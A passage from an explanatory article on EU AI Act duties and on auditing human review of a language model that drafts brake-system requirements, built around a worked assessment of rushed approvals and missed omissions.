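Even after those dates, the brake company will probably not have to comply with either article. EU vehicle approval law is in Section B of Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, lists the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products and omits Articles 14 and 26. The EU can still add similar requirements to its vehicle rules. A model that drafts requirements is even further from the Act's scope, because it is an office tool rather than a component of the car.

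Manufacturers of Section A products, such as medical devices, may have to comply with both Article 14 and Article 26 if they build high-risk AI into the product. The Commission can limit Article 14 for them where sector law already gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. Article 26 is not on the list of provisions the Commission can limit.

One duty already applies to the brake company. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required anyone who uses AI professionally to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, though not to guarantee any particular level. A certificate from an AI course may therefore help the company comply, but it doesn't show whether an engineer can find an omission in a brake requirement.

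### Two identical hazard tables

Suppose two suppliers submit identical tables of 30 hazards for the same brake controller. At the first supplier, engineers searched for the hazards themselves and used AI only to format the results. At the second, a model listed the hazards and an engineer accepted them. As Siddique warned, an assessor can't tell from the tables alone which deserves more confidence.

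Both tables list the same 30 real hazards, but they differ as evidence that the list is complete. If experienced engineers searched independently and found only these 30, that is some evidence that few others remain. If an engineer read the model's list and agreed with it, that is much weaker evidence, because the engineer may not have looked for anything else.

Siddique suggests three questions for assessors:

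1. Which working arrangement produced each part of the analysis?
2. If the AI worked first and people reviewed its output, does it find enough of the hazards on comparable tasks?
3. Where did the safety claims come from?

The company can answer the first question with records of who opened what and when. If an engineer saved a list of hazards on Monday and first opened the AI's draft on Tuesday, the draft didn't influence the list, unless the engineer saw a copy elsewhere.

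The second question is much harder to answer because, to compare the AI with the 84% threshold from Siddique's formula, the company would need a complete list of the hazards, which nobody has before deployment. It could test the model on older systems whose hazards became known through accidents, but the result might overstate the model's ability because its training data may include accounts of those accidents.

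The third question is meant to identify analyses in which the AI found most of the hazards and people only edited them. Counting the lines the AI wrote could mislead an assessor, because it hardly matters that a model wrote the final wording if an engineer had already listed 25 of the 30 hazards independently. The company should record who identified each hazard first and whether anyone else found it separately.

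### An audit of the brake review

Suppose an I3 assessor examines the brake company's claim that human review justifies TD1 for its language model. The company submits its review procedure, the engineers' training certificates, timesheets for 120 hours and 1,000 signed approvals. It also submits 40 lists of expected conditions, one for each function, which the engineers were supposed to write before they opened the draft. In a test, the engineers caught 27 of 30 planted errors (90%).

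The assessor picks 25 requirements at random from the released set and traces each one back to its review. One changed after the engineer approved it. With such a small sample, the true share of requirements that changed after approval could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%, so the assessor has a program compare all 1,000 requirements with the versions the engineers signed. The program finds 9 that changed.

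The assessor then sorts all the approvals by engineer and time. On the last Friday of the review, one engineer approved 40 requirements in 20 minutes, or one every 30 seconds. At 6 minutes each, the 40 requirements should have taken 4 hours. The random sample had about a 64% chance of including at least one of these approvals, but each looks normal on its own. The timesheets didn't reveal the problem either, because the 120 hours recorded were enough for the whole review.

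The engineer offers a possible innocent explanation, saying they read the requirements on Thursday and entered all the decisions on Friday. The assessor checks the specification's access log, which shows that the engineer opened the relevant pages for only 12 of the 40 requirements.

An engineer from another project then spends 4 hours rereading the 40 requirements and finds no errors. The company argues that the hurried approvals did no harm. However, if 3% of the requirements the model writes are wrong, a set of 40 has about a 30% chance of containing no errors even if nobody reviews it. The PCAOB similarly judges the severity of a weakness in financial controls by what could get through, whether or not anything has.

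The assessor's findings for the six claims are:

| Claim | Finding |
|---|---|
| Every item reaches review | 9 requirements changed after approval |
| Reviewers are competent | The file has certificates but no results from unaided work |
| They have enough time | The total is sufficient, but one engineer approved 40 requirements in 20 minutes |
| They are independent enough | Engineers saved 7 of the 40 lists after opening the draft |
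| They find the errors that matter | They caught all 24 planted wrong numbers but only 3 of 6 planted omissions |
| Failures lead to action | Nobody noticed the hurried approvals before the audit |

The 40 approvals are the most embarrassing finding, but even if nobody properly checked any of them, the overall detection rate would fall only from 70% to about 67%. The more serious problem is that the company had no way to notice them. If engineers had rushed through 400 requirements in the same way, the rate would have fallen to 42% and the file would have looked much the same.

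The planted omissions weaken the TD1 claim more. The 90% in the company's file comes mostly from wrong numbers, which are easier to catch. The review caught 3 of the 6 omissions, so the true detection rate for omissions could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, too wide a range to support a high degree of confidence. The assessor might accept TD1 for wrong numbers once the company has rechecked the 9 altered requirements. But the assessor rates the review TD3 for omissions, which makes the model as a whole TCL3.

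The company decides to improve the review rather than qualify the model. The software will now block approval until the engineer enters the relevant line of the specification, and will cancel the approval if anyone later edits the requirement. It will also alert the quality manager when someone approves more than five requirements in ten minutes. For the next two drafts, the company will plant 30 omissions and report them separately from the wrong numbers.

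The assessor can judge the design of these changes immediately but can't yet tell whether they work. Under AS 2201, a new control has to run long enough for auditors to test it before they can rely on it. The brake company must finish the two drafts with the model still at TCL3 before it can ask for TD1 again.
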